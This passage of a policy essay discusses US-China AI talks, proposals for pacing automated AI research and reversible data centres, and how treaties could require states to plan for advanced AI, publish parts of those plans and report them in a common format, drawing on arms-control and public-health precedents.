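American officials have talked more openly about the lead in AI than about restraint. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China were possible because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he went further, saying that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that Washington would regard a Chinese lead as intolerable. The same fear underlies "Mushroom Cloud Computing", with the countries reversed.

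The talks have so far been modest. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gives the AI talks a regular schedule, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel the countries had agreed on in September, or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but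 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase alone commits neither country to anything specific. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The lack of a definition matters for an alert channel because officials on each side need to agree on what to report. BigGo Finance also reported that the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

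China's public position favours cooperation in more general terms. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Such a statement is easy to support, but China's actions are difficult to check against it.

The two governments have partly answered one of the five questions, the one about warnings. They addressed restraint in their 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. Other countries have to infer American policy on access from its export rules, which are inconsistent. Fist and colleagues note that the United States restricts the best chips but has approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful older chip, and lets Chinese companies rent the most powerful chips abroad.

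### The Institute for Progress's proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about AI taking over AI research, which might make progress much faster. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's argument and made 23 recommendations, two of them about working with other countries.

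Fist and colleagues propose that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. American and Chinese companies have already signed one set of voluntary safety commitments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The two governments would also discuss which technologies each country could use to verify an agreement, and whether they or a third party would do the auditing. The second recommendation is that countries with national AI institutes help with both tasks. The existing network of such institutes has ten members, including Britain, Kenya and Singapore but not China. Fist and colleagues want the network to work with China too.

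Neither proposal requires anyone to slow down now. Fist and colleagues interpret "pacing" as an if-then rule. Experts would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computers and staff to safety research or to applications of existing AI. A government could put this rule into an international plan almost unchanged, as a conditional promise with a measurable trigger.

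The same report also recommends extending the American lead. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and is about eight months ahead in capability. Tighter export controls and measures against copying from American models could, at best, extend the eight-month lead to more than two years. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead would give the United States time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

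Beijing would read both sets of recommendations, and an invitation to write safety guidelines together may look less friendly beside a plan to widen the US advantage in computing power over China from tenfold to more than a hundredfold. In the earlier calculation, a longer lead could raise both p and L. China could take some comfort from Fist and colleagues' own figures, since they think training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a hundredfold advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of about two years if both countries learn the better methods. The United States would do well to publish what it intends to do with that time.

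### The deal in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a far more demanding agreement. In this scenario, which its writers present as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, explained the deal's four principles in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The countries would ban sudden bursts of progress driven by automated AI research, publish everything about how their companies train AI, let companies in other countries catch up, and make the build-up of computing power reversible.

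Under most agreements to limit AI, companies would keep building data centres while the limits were in force. If the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and would go faster than if nobody had paused. Kokotajlo's group therefore wants reversibility, meaning that each side could destroy the other's new data centres. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or both could build in places where an attack would be less likely to start a world war, such as Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones.

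The leading state could place its new data centres in countries such as Mongolia and Canada, where they could be destroyed if it broke the deal. Its promise of restraint would then have much more force, because breaking it would mean losing much of its new computing power. But the threat to destroy the data centres conflicts with promises about access. By the 2030s, hospitals and businesses in many countries might depend on them, so the plan would need to explain how customers would keep basic services. Mongolia and Canada might also object to hosting targets.

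The deal would share AI itself, not only its proceeds, which makes it attractive to states outside the race. But its writers put the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. A government could act in that order without accepting the rest of the scenario, and doing so would avoid the deadlock in which each side waits for the other.

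### Whether governments can know what they will want

A government may sincerely promise restraint, then find that its lead is worth far more than it expected. For example, in 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the technology. By January 1950, after the negotiations had failed and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, President Truman had decided to develop a hydrogen bomb. An election can change a government's aims even faster. On this view, an international plan for advanced AI is a guess about what people who may not yet be in office will want.

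Experts disagree about what makes the race dangerous. Root (2026) uses game theory in a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that accumulating shared risks, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. A government persuaded by Kreps would be reluctant to promise a slowdown.

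The objection is strong against detailed promises about a distant future, but much weaker against a promise to report a runaway system, because presumably no government wants its rival to mistake an accident for an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever path AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. That advice supports narrow promises that prevent catastrophes and counts against broad ones that would constrain a future government.

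The AI Futures Project admits that predicting the effects of its proposal is like predicting how best to fight a third world war. It considers the attempt worthwhile anyway, just as the American military plays through detailed scenarios about Taiwan. The comparison is fair for the government that writes the plan, but less helpful to foreign readers, who need to know which parts will still hold if that government changes its mind.

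A government can help other states prepare by promising them notice before it changes its AI plan. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it first gave Russia the six months' notice the treaty required. Six months could be too long in a fast AI race, so a similar rule for AI plans would need an emergency clause. If the government plans to share its gains from AI, it should publish a formula instead of a fixed sum. For example, if it promised 1% of any growth above the previous ten-year average, it would owe almost nothing if AI had little effect on growth, and a great deal if AI raised growth as much as optimists expect.

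## What to publish and what to keep confidential

An international plan can only influence other governments if they can read it, whereas a ministry can pay benefits or shut down a data centre without publishing its instructions. This is probably why Finke asks states to publish their international plans but only to develop domestic ones, although the paper gives no reason. This division is too simple, because citizens need to know much of what is in a domestic plan, and parts of an international plan, such as how the government would detect a secret AI project, lose their value once a rival has read them.

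### What publication adds

Publishing a plan means rivals have to guess less. If officials in Beijing know that Washington would ask for an inspection before suspending its limits on AI, they don't have to prepare for a sudden suspension. Publication also lets other governments copy good ideas, such as a well-designed trigger for unemployment payments, and notice where plans clash. Without it, ten governments might all plan to rent emergency computing capacity from the same company in Ireland and not find out until they all tried to rent it.

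Publishing a plan lets citizens object to it. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on surviving a nuclear attack at home. It had meant to hold the booklet back until war looked likely. Many readers thought the advice useless, and the historian E. P. Thompson replied with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, which helped revive the campaign against nuclear weapons. Ministers may have regretted publishing the booklet, but people learned what the plan offered them while there was still time to argue about it.

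The UK government, by contrast, kept its report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 influenza rehearsal, confidential until October 2020, months after a newspaper had leaked it. Most care homes had never heard about a weakness described in the report, so they could not press ministers to fix it. Publication might still not have been enough to get it fixed.

Finke relies mostly on governments' concern for their reputation to secure compliance, but that concern has an effect only if people know what their government promised. This is a reason to publish the domestic plan as well as the international one. Voters who lose their jobs will care a great deal about whether the government pays the benefits it promised, and probably much less about whether it kept its word to a foreign rival.

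### What publication costs

A plan that lists the hospitals without working generators helps the ministry that has to buy the generators, but it also helps an attacker. Even a plan with no such list can reveal weaknesses by what it leaves out.

Publishing a threshold gives other states a reason to stay just below it. Under a European agreement on military transparency, a state must invite foreign observers to most exercises with at least 13,000 troops. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, while Western governments estimated that several times as many took part. If a government announced that it would retaliate against any cyberattack that cut off power to a million homes, an attacker might stop at 900,000. A government can publish the kind of attack it would respond to and keep the number confidential, though its allies will then be less sure of what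 it will do.

Companies react to published plans too. A government that announces a future tax on profits from AI gives companies time to move those profits abroad, so it may want to pass the law before it describes the tax in detail. Publishing a plan also makes it more embarrassing to revise when circumstances change, as they often will with AI.

Fear of alarming the public is a weaker reason for secrecy. In November 2024 Sweden began sending a brochure about crisis and war to more than five million households, and people did not panic. The brochure told them what to do, which probably helped. A plan that predicted the loss of two million jobs without offering help would be inadequate as well as more frightening.

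### Why a rival may ignore a promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when both lose something by fighting. Suppose two states are dividing 100 dollars, and either could start a war that would cost each of them 20 and give the winner the whole 100. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth an average of 30 dollars to each, so both would accept any split that gives each at least 30. If both feel certain of winning, each demands at least 80, and no split can satisfy both. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know about their strength and intentions, but Fearon argues that states often don't because each can gain by lying.

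In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to demand from another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. The threatened state can first announce what it would defend. If a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will choose whichever one leads to the smallest demand, however willing it is to fight. The aggressor therefore learns nothing from the announcement and demands the same amount whatever it hears, so the risk of war stays the same.

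Fearon's main example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

If the country leading in AI publishes a promise of restraint, a rival will suspect it of pretending to be gentler than it is, just as the Germans suspected Russia of pretending to be tougher than it was.

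Suppose the rival will strike if it thinks the chance of later coercion is above 30%, and its estimate starts at 40%. Of 100 governments that might be in the lead, it expects 40 to coerce it and 60 to leave it alone. If all 100 would publish a promise of restraint, the estimate stays at 40% and the rival strikes. If all 60 peaceful governments but only 20 of the coercive ones would publish, the rival's estimate for a government that publishes falls to 20/80, or 25%, and it holds back.

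The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

| Coercive governments that publish | Peaceful governments that publish | Estimate for a state that publishes | Estimate for a state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40% | No such state |
| 80% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 31% | 57% |

With these numbers, a promise prevents a strike only if coercive governments are less than 64% as likely to publish as peaceful ones. Publication doesn't make governments look safer on average. When half of the coercive governments publish, the rival trusts 80 states more and 20 states much less, and its average estimate of the chance that a state is coercive is still 40%. A peaceful government that fails to publish, perhaps because its ministries can't agree on a text, will look more dangerous than it did before anyone published.

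If a treaty requires every signatory to publish, coercive and peaceful governments will both do it, as in the top row of the table, so a rival will learn little from the mere fact that a state has filed. Finke's relaxation condition gives coercive governments another reason to file, because any that want a higher cap on AI training must file a report to get one. The drafters should therefore ask for promises that a coercive government would find hard to make.

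Other states can believe some parts of a published plan because the government would gain nothing by lying about them. One example is the telephone number of the office that receives warnings about runaway AI systems. Fearon acknowledges in a footnote that announcements that a state loses nothing by making can still affect some kinds of bargaining. They work best when both sides want the same thing, which is often true of warnings but rarely of military advantage.

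### What would put off a coercive government

The risk to a government's reputation can't do much to deter false promises unless the promises are specific. Suppose a false promise is worth 20 to a coercive government because it prevents a strike, and the government would lose 50 in trade if caught breaking it. The government gains from making the promise if the chance of getting caught is below 40%. A promise to "use AI responsibly" is so vague that the chance is close to zero. But if the government promised foreign customers twelve months' notice before cutting off their AI services, they would notice a breach on the first day.

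A government can also reassure others by giving up some of its advantage in advance. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Western governments had reason to take this more seriously than ordinary statements about peace, because a country planning an invasion would have wanted to keep the tanks. A state leading in AI could similarly let customers keep working copies of older models, or build data centres where its rival could destroy them, as the AI Futures Project suggests. Either step would reduce what the state could gain by coercion, so a peaceful government would lose less that it wanted than a coercive one would.

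Fearon lists five common ways to make an announcement costly: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and creating political costs at home if the announcement proves false. The four military ones mostly show toughness, so they are little use for showing restraint. Political scientists call the domestic costs "audience costs". In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. In a 2011 study of real crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that audience costs were usually small, because leaders avoid clear threats and voters care more about the policy than about consistency.

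Audience costs are probably even weaker for promises of restraint. Many American voters would forgive a president who broke a promise to go easy on China, and some would be pleased. Fearon adds that leaders who are perfectly secure at home can't use audience costs. Xi Jinping may be nearly that secure, although Jessica Weeks has argued that senior officials in some authoritarian systems can punish a leader. An international plan would get more force from penalties abroad, such as lost customers, or from a law requiring a legislative vote before the government could break the promise.

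When leaders stake their reputation on a public threat, they can also make war more likely, according to Fearon, because they find it harder to back down. A government should therefore publish its promises of restraint in detail and make threats sparingly.

Even a promise that everyone believes may not be enough, because states can know each other's intentions perfectly and still be unable to rely on them later. This is Fearon's other explanation for war. In the example, suppose the rival's estimate has fallen to 25%, but it thinks a peaceful government has a one-in-ten chance of being replaced by a coercive one while the lead lasts. The total risk is then 25% plus a tenth of the remaining 75%, or 32.5%, and the rival still strikes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this commitment problem contributes more than private information to the risk of a pre-emptive war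 before one state builds superintelligence. If so, publication can solve only the smaller part of the problem, and the rest depends on arrangements that would also bind the next government.

### Openness that also exposes

Inspections could make a state's promises easier to believe, but they reveal more than whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control, because an agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. They count voluntary reports as a form of openness, because readers can infer more from a report than its writers intended.

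In their model, a state that arms secretly succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring catches the attempt with probability τ. In either case it loses S, the reward for complying. Let G be the value of succeeding and k the cost of trying. If the model's discounting of future gains is left out, the state complies when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

With S = 40, G = 100 and k = 2, a state with a 20% chance of success complies if monitoring catches at least 31% of failed attempts. If its chance of success rises to 30%, monitoring must catch at least 57%. Suppose that any monitoring good enough to catch more than half would also reveal how to attack the state's defences. Then an agreement that was possible at 20% becomes impossible at 30%. AI could cause this change by speeding up weapons research.

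Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces because they would have revealed how weak some of those forces were. But the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

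According to Coe and Vaynman, openness is most dangerous when the sites that inspectors visit contain other secrets, and when the state normally reveals little about itself. Publication would therefore be riskier for some signatories than for others. American companies and newspapers already disclose a lot about the country's AI industry, so a published plan would add fairly little. China's government controls the press and reveals less, so its plan could show foreign readers for the first time how its ministries divide up the work. Chinese negotiators may reasonably object that requiring every state to publish the same kinds of documents would be unequal.

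AI makes it harder to publish part of a plan while keeping the rest confidential. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that AI and small satellites help states check compliance but also help them spy, so better monitoring does not always make agreements easier. Within minutes, an AI system could compare a published plan with company accounts, job advertisements and satellite images. Before publishing a plan, officials should have an AI model try to work out the confidential parts from the public ones.

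### What states disclose about biological defence

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987. They cover laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, biological defence programmes and past offensive work, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The form on defence programmes covers their aims, funding and main lines of research, and the location, size and staff of their laboratories, but not which diseases the country would be unable to stop. States have thus agreed to describe in fair detail what they are doing about a threat without listing their weaknesses.

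The treaty has no inspectors, and the declarations are a poor test of honesty. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while running a huge, secret biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet collapse. This is an example of the top row of the table, since a state that was breaking the treaty filed declarations alongside states that were keeping it.

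The treaty now has 189 members, and a record 113 of them filed declarations in 2024. In August 2025 the head of the support unit told delegates that 102 states had filed so far that year, 67 of them by the April deadline, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, 2025). Thirty-five states had never filed, down from 62 in 2020. About 35% of the declarations filed in 2025 were open to the public, and only other members could read the rest. The public could therefore read a current declaration from roughly one member in five.

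For *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, some of whom doubted that declarations were complete and accurate. They also note that fewer than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members filed declarations in any year before 2021. Members disagree about whether filing is compulsory, which probably keeps the numbers down. They have given nobody the job of analysing the declarations, and they rarely do it themselves. When the convention's support unit polled about 60 officials who handle the declarations, 7% said they regularly looked at those of other countries and 59% said they hardly or never did. The poll covered people at one workshop, so the true figures may differ, but declarations can do little to build trust between governments if few officials read them. An agreement on AI should therefore fund staff to read the plans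 that countries submit.

Filing a form has benefits even if nobody reads it. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information helped them understand their own country's laboratories and find gaps in its laws. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) adds that the process makes ministries talk to each other when they otherwise wouldn't. The paper also notes that improving the forms by asking for more detail could reduce the number of states that file. Compulsory publication might have the same effect, because nearly two-thirds of the states that filed in 2025 restricted access, and some would presumably stop filing if they lost that option.

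### What states disclose about military plans

The Vienna Document comes closer to an international plan because it covers intentions as well as existing forces. It is politically binding on the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States and Russia, and it provides for inspections and advance notice of exercises (German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025)). Members exchange data on their troops and major weapons each December. They also share defence plans and budgets during the year (OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*).

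Under the Vienna Document's chapter on defence planning, states are asked to report their intentions "in the medium to long term" for their forces, along with their doctrine and budgets (quoted in Miotto, 2025). Any member can ask another to clarify its report. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposes adding military AI to this exchange. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to admit the limits and biases of their AI software to an adversary, but that even states that distrust each other are likely to share doctrines and information about how they organise their forces. As evidence, Miotto cites the 16 voluntary cybersecurity measures that OSCE members agreed on between 2013 and 2016, which include exchanges about doctrine. This is encouraging because an international plan for advanced AI would consist largely of doctrine, although Miotto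 is writing about much narrower AI.

The war in Ukraine shows the limits of such exchanges. In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered near its border, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation. Russia did not give one, and invaded within two weeks. In January 2023 Russia told the OSCE that it would not supply its annual data, according to European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). The Arms Control Association considers that this essentially suspended Russia's part in the annual exchange. Russia has since invoked reciprocity in a statement to the OSCE, complaining that Czechia and Ukraine had not sent it their calendars of military activities.

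The exchange could not restrain a government that had decided on war. It did let Ukraine put a formal question to Russia, and Russia's refusal to answer was a warning, as a state's silence is in the worked example. The later dispute is a problem for any duty to publish, because once one state stops, others have an excuse to stop too. An AI agreement should require each signatory to keep publishing the parts that protect everyone, such as contacts for warnings, even if its rival has stopped.

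### Sorting the contents

Officials should sort each item by what a hostile reader could do with it, whichever plan it belongs to:

- **Public part:** anything that a hostile reader could not use to do serious harm. If the details are dangerous but other people need to know the main point, the government publishes a general version.
- **Confidential annex:** dangerous details that the review body needs in order to judge the plan, provided the government could repair the damage from a leak, for example by replacing a generator or changing a procedure.
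- **Kept by the government:** details that would do lasting harm if they leaked, and dangerous details that the review body doesn't need. The annex records only that they exist and which office holds them.

Applied to both plans, the rule gives results like these:

| Subject | Public part | Confidential annex | Kept by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Triggers, payments and the office that pays | Weak points in the payment system, until officials fix them | Personal records |
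| Shutdown powers | Who can give an order, and when it lapses | How long shutdowns took in drills | Access codes |
| Essential services | The minimum service operators must keep without AI | Regions with too little backup, and deadlines for fixing it | Sites whose loss would cut off a whole region |
| Restraint | The promise, and how others can check it | How officials check that their own forces comply | Military plans |
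| Secret projects | Steps and deadlines before the state suspends its limits | The kinds of evidence that would start those steps | Intelligence sources |
| Warnings | The contact office and the promised response time | Mistakes made in drills | Software flaws that nobody has fixed |

Under this rule, a state would publish most of its plan for lost jobs and much less of its plan for emergencies. Finke's distinction holds only in part, since the promises in an international plan are public but the evidence behind some decisions is not. Splitting documents this way is routine. For example, American banks already submit plans for their own failure with a public part and a confidential part.

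The more people can read a confidential annex, the more likely it is to leak. The online platform for biological declarations has more than 440 registered users from 126 countries. If each reader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking an annex in a given year, an annex with 440 readers would leak in about 36% of years, and one with ten readers in about 1%. Most annexes should therefore go only to a few named staff of the review body. A government could still show an item to another state, such as a neighbour that shares its electricity grid.

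Governments will be tempted to put embarrassing items in the annex along with dangerous ones. To make this harder, the public part should list the heading of every item in the annex and give a reason for withholding it. Each item should also become public after two years unless the government renews the restriction and the review body agrees that the danger remains. Under that rule, the British government would have had to publish the Cygnus findings, including a shortage of social care, around the end of 2018 or justify keeping them secret.

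## Writing the treaty duty and the report form

An agreement to limit AI that required governments to plan would have precedents. States have had to hold contingency plans for oil spills since 1995, and treaties on chemical weapons, climate change and pandemics include related duties. The exact wording matters because a state that is only required to have a plan can file it away and ignore it. If the duty is only to report on plans, a state can comply by truthfully reporting that it has none.

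### What treaties already require

Governments negotiated the oil pollution convention in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. It took effect on 13 May 1995, according to LegaCarta's *International Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-operation*. Each party must have "a national contingency plan for preparedness and response" that shows how the public and private bodies involved work together, and must give the current version to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The treaty text, in Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *International Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-Operation* (2001), also requires each party to name a responsible authority, a contact point for reports of spills, and an authority that can ask for foreign help or agree to give it.

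A plan that only described who works with whom would probably satisfy this minimum, because exercises, equipment and detailed response plans come in a separate paragraph that applies to each party "within its capabilities". The convention also covers private operators by requiring emergency plans for ships, offshore platforms and the ports a government selects. The plans for platforms and ports must fit the national system. An AI agreement could require such plans from large data centres and AI developers, which would help a minister who had to order one of them to shut down.

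The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, also requires national plans. Under Article 15, each party "shall develop" plans for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response (copy in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Article 4, on prevention and surveillance, is weaker. It calls for "plans, programmes and/or other actions", subject to the availability of resources (WHO, 2025), so a state could comply with that article without writing a plan.

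The Pandemic Agreement does not bind anyone yet. States cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. In May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year, according to PAHO, the health organisation for the Americas. In November negotiators again committed to finishing in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After that, the agreement will take effect 30 days after the sixtieth country ratifies it (WHO, 2025). A dispute over sharing benefits is therefore delaying a much less controversial duty to plan. An AI agreement that shared the gains from AI could stall in the same way, so its drafters should let the planning duty start before the rest is settled.

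Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state decide how far to protect its soldiers and civilians against chemical attack. It does not require a plan, but each state "shall provide annually" information on its protective programme to the OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that administers the convention. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) shows that only 69 of the 193 members filed in 2025, and 17 of those reported that they had no programme or protective measures. Another 96 had filed at least once in earlier years, and 28 had never filed. The states that did not file in 2025 include the Netherlands, which hosts the OPCW, and Japan, where a cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

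*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty, comes closest among texts on AI to creating a planning duty. It proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI later chose. Article IV commits each state to develop emergency plans and test them regularly, to show that it can "swiftly detect and halt dangerous artificial intelligence development", for example by stopping a training run as it crosses the limit or cutting off access to a dangerous model. The tests make this clause stronger than the oil convention's minimum, but the article does not require a state to show its plans to anyone. The plans also deal only with stopping AI, so a state could comply fully without knowing how it would pay displaced workers.

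Article 24 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to report, within two years of joining, what it has already done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. Parties then report periodically, in a format they choose together. As of October, only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs four more ratifications to take effect, and because the Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of them must come from members.

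| Treaty | What a state must do | Who can read the result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution convention | Have a plan and send it to the IMO | Other parties, on request | No date |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X | Describe any protective programme | Other members, on request | Every year |
| Paris Agreement | Prepare a climate plan, submit it and keep it current | Everyone | Every five years |
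| Pandemic Agreement (not in force) | Develop plans and report on how it applies the agreement | Everyone, except for confidential parts | The parties will decide |
| Miotti's draft | Develop and test emergency plans | No rule | Tests at "regular intervals" |
| Council of Europe AI convention (not in force) | Report on what it has done | The other parties | Within two years, then periodically |

### Having, submitting, publishing or carrying out a plan

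A duty to have a plan is the easiest kind for a government to accept, but also the hardest for others to check. Requiring governments to submit the plan adds little burden and at least lets other states know that it exists. An AI agreement should require both, along with publication of the plan's public part. The review body should publish that part, as WHO's secretariat will under the Pandemic Agreement, because a ministry might delay an awkward plan or put it somewhere hard to find.

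A duty to carry out the whole plan would probably produce weaker plans, even though it sounds like the strongest option. If a government could break the treaty by missing any target in its own plan, its lawyers would take out the ambitious targets. The government might also have to carry out a measure that events had made pointless.

The Paris Agreement avoids this problem. Parties must "prepare, communicate and maintain" climate plans and pursue policies aimed at achieving them, but missing a target does not break the agreement. American negotiators cared a great deal about this distinction because a binding target might have needed the approval of the US Senate, which would have refused. In the last hours of the 2015 conference, they found that the final draft said developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies, not "should" as they had expected. The organisers changed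 the word as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening.

For AI, drafters could make the preparations binding and leave the response to the government's judgement. Suppose a state has promised to pass a law on emergency payments by June and to test the payment system by December. It fully controls both, and other states can see whether it has done them. Drafters would find it harder to settle in advance whether the state should start the payments on a particular day three years later. For the international plan, the treaty should also require states to tell the other signatories before departing from a published promise, or within a day if an emergency leaves no time.

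### What a common format can do

Finke's wording calls for a report "in a specified format". The Paris Agreement is the best test of how far a common format helps, because nearly every country has submitted climate plans under it.

Since 2018 the Paris rules have standardised the information that must accompany a plan, listing it under seven headings. It includes the base year, the period the plan covers, the gases and sectors included, the methods of calculation, and why the country considers its plan fair. Each country chooses its own target and what kind of target to set. In their first plans, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, India promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 33–35% from 2005, and China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Each promise is clear enough by itself, but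 to compare them a reader has to forecast the growth of the Indian and Chinese economies.

The Paris rules are stricter about past emissions. Countries report these in tables with the same categories and units, though poorer countries have some flexibility. Governments accepted this more readily because reporting past emissions does not commit them to anything. In an AI report form, the treaty could likewise fix the planning situations, the units and the items every answer must contain, and let each state choose its measures and the threshold for each trigger. Germany and Indonesia have good reasons to choose different unemployment thresholds, but both can state theirs as a percentage, from a named source, over a stated period.

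The common format has not made governments file on time. Only about a dozen parties met the February 2025 deadline for new climate plans, and Finke counts 57 by September. More than 110 had filed by the time the annual climate conference opened in Belém that November. The European Union's joint plan counts as 28 of these, one for the EU itself and one for each of its 27 members. Many governments seem to have treated the conference as the real deadline, because ministers would have to explain a missing plan there in person. An AI agreement should therefore set its deadline a few weeks before the signatories' annual meeting.

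Making the form very short does not seem to solve the problem either. OPCW's *Submission of Information Regarding National Programmes Related to Protective Purposes* (2004) contains the form for Article X, which has 20 items. Apart from the country's name and the year, only four items require any writing, and the rest are made up of 32 yes-or-no boxes. An official who knew the subject could probably complete it in an afternoon. Yet only 36% of OPCW members filed in 2025, while 60% of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed their longer declarations in 2024. The two treaties differ in other ways, so length may have little to do with the difference in filing rates, but the comparison gives drafters no reason to reduce the form to tick boxes.

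Tick boxes also provide very little information. One item in the Article X form asks whether the country holds exercises for chemical attacks on civilians. A country could tick "yes" whether it had trained a single fire station or rehearsed in every city. The form has no room for the date of an exercise, the number of people involved or any fault it exposed.

### Deadlines and updates

The oil convention requires "current information" but sets no date, so it is hard to show that a state is late. Article X reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention are due within 120 days of the end of the year. That convention took effect in April 1997, but its members did not adopt a form setting out what to report until 30 November 2004, after a review conference in 2003 had asked them to hurry.

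The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid a similar delay by attaching the first version of the form to the treaty. The form will need frequent changes, and amending a treaty is slow, so the drafters could borrow a procedure from the Pandemic Agreement. Its parties may let a technical annex take effect six months after notification for every state that has not objected. States that objected to a new form would keep using the old one, but a few states with an outdated form would do less harm than having no form for seven years.

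Five years between plans, as under the Paris Agreement, would be far too long for AI. A yearly report is more realistic, with some items due sooner. A new signatory could name its contact office within 30 days, complete the emergency and warning sections within six months, and finish the rest within a year. A government should report a changed telephone number or trigger to the review body within a week. Even if nothing has changed, it should confirm this every year, because readers cannot otherwise tell an up-to-date plan from a forgotten one.

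### Help for poorer states

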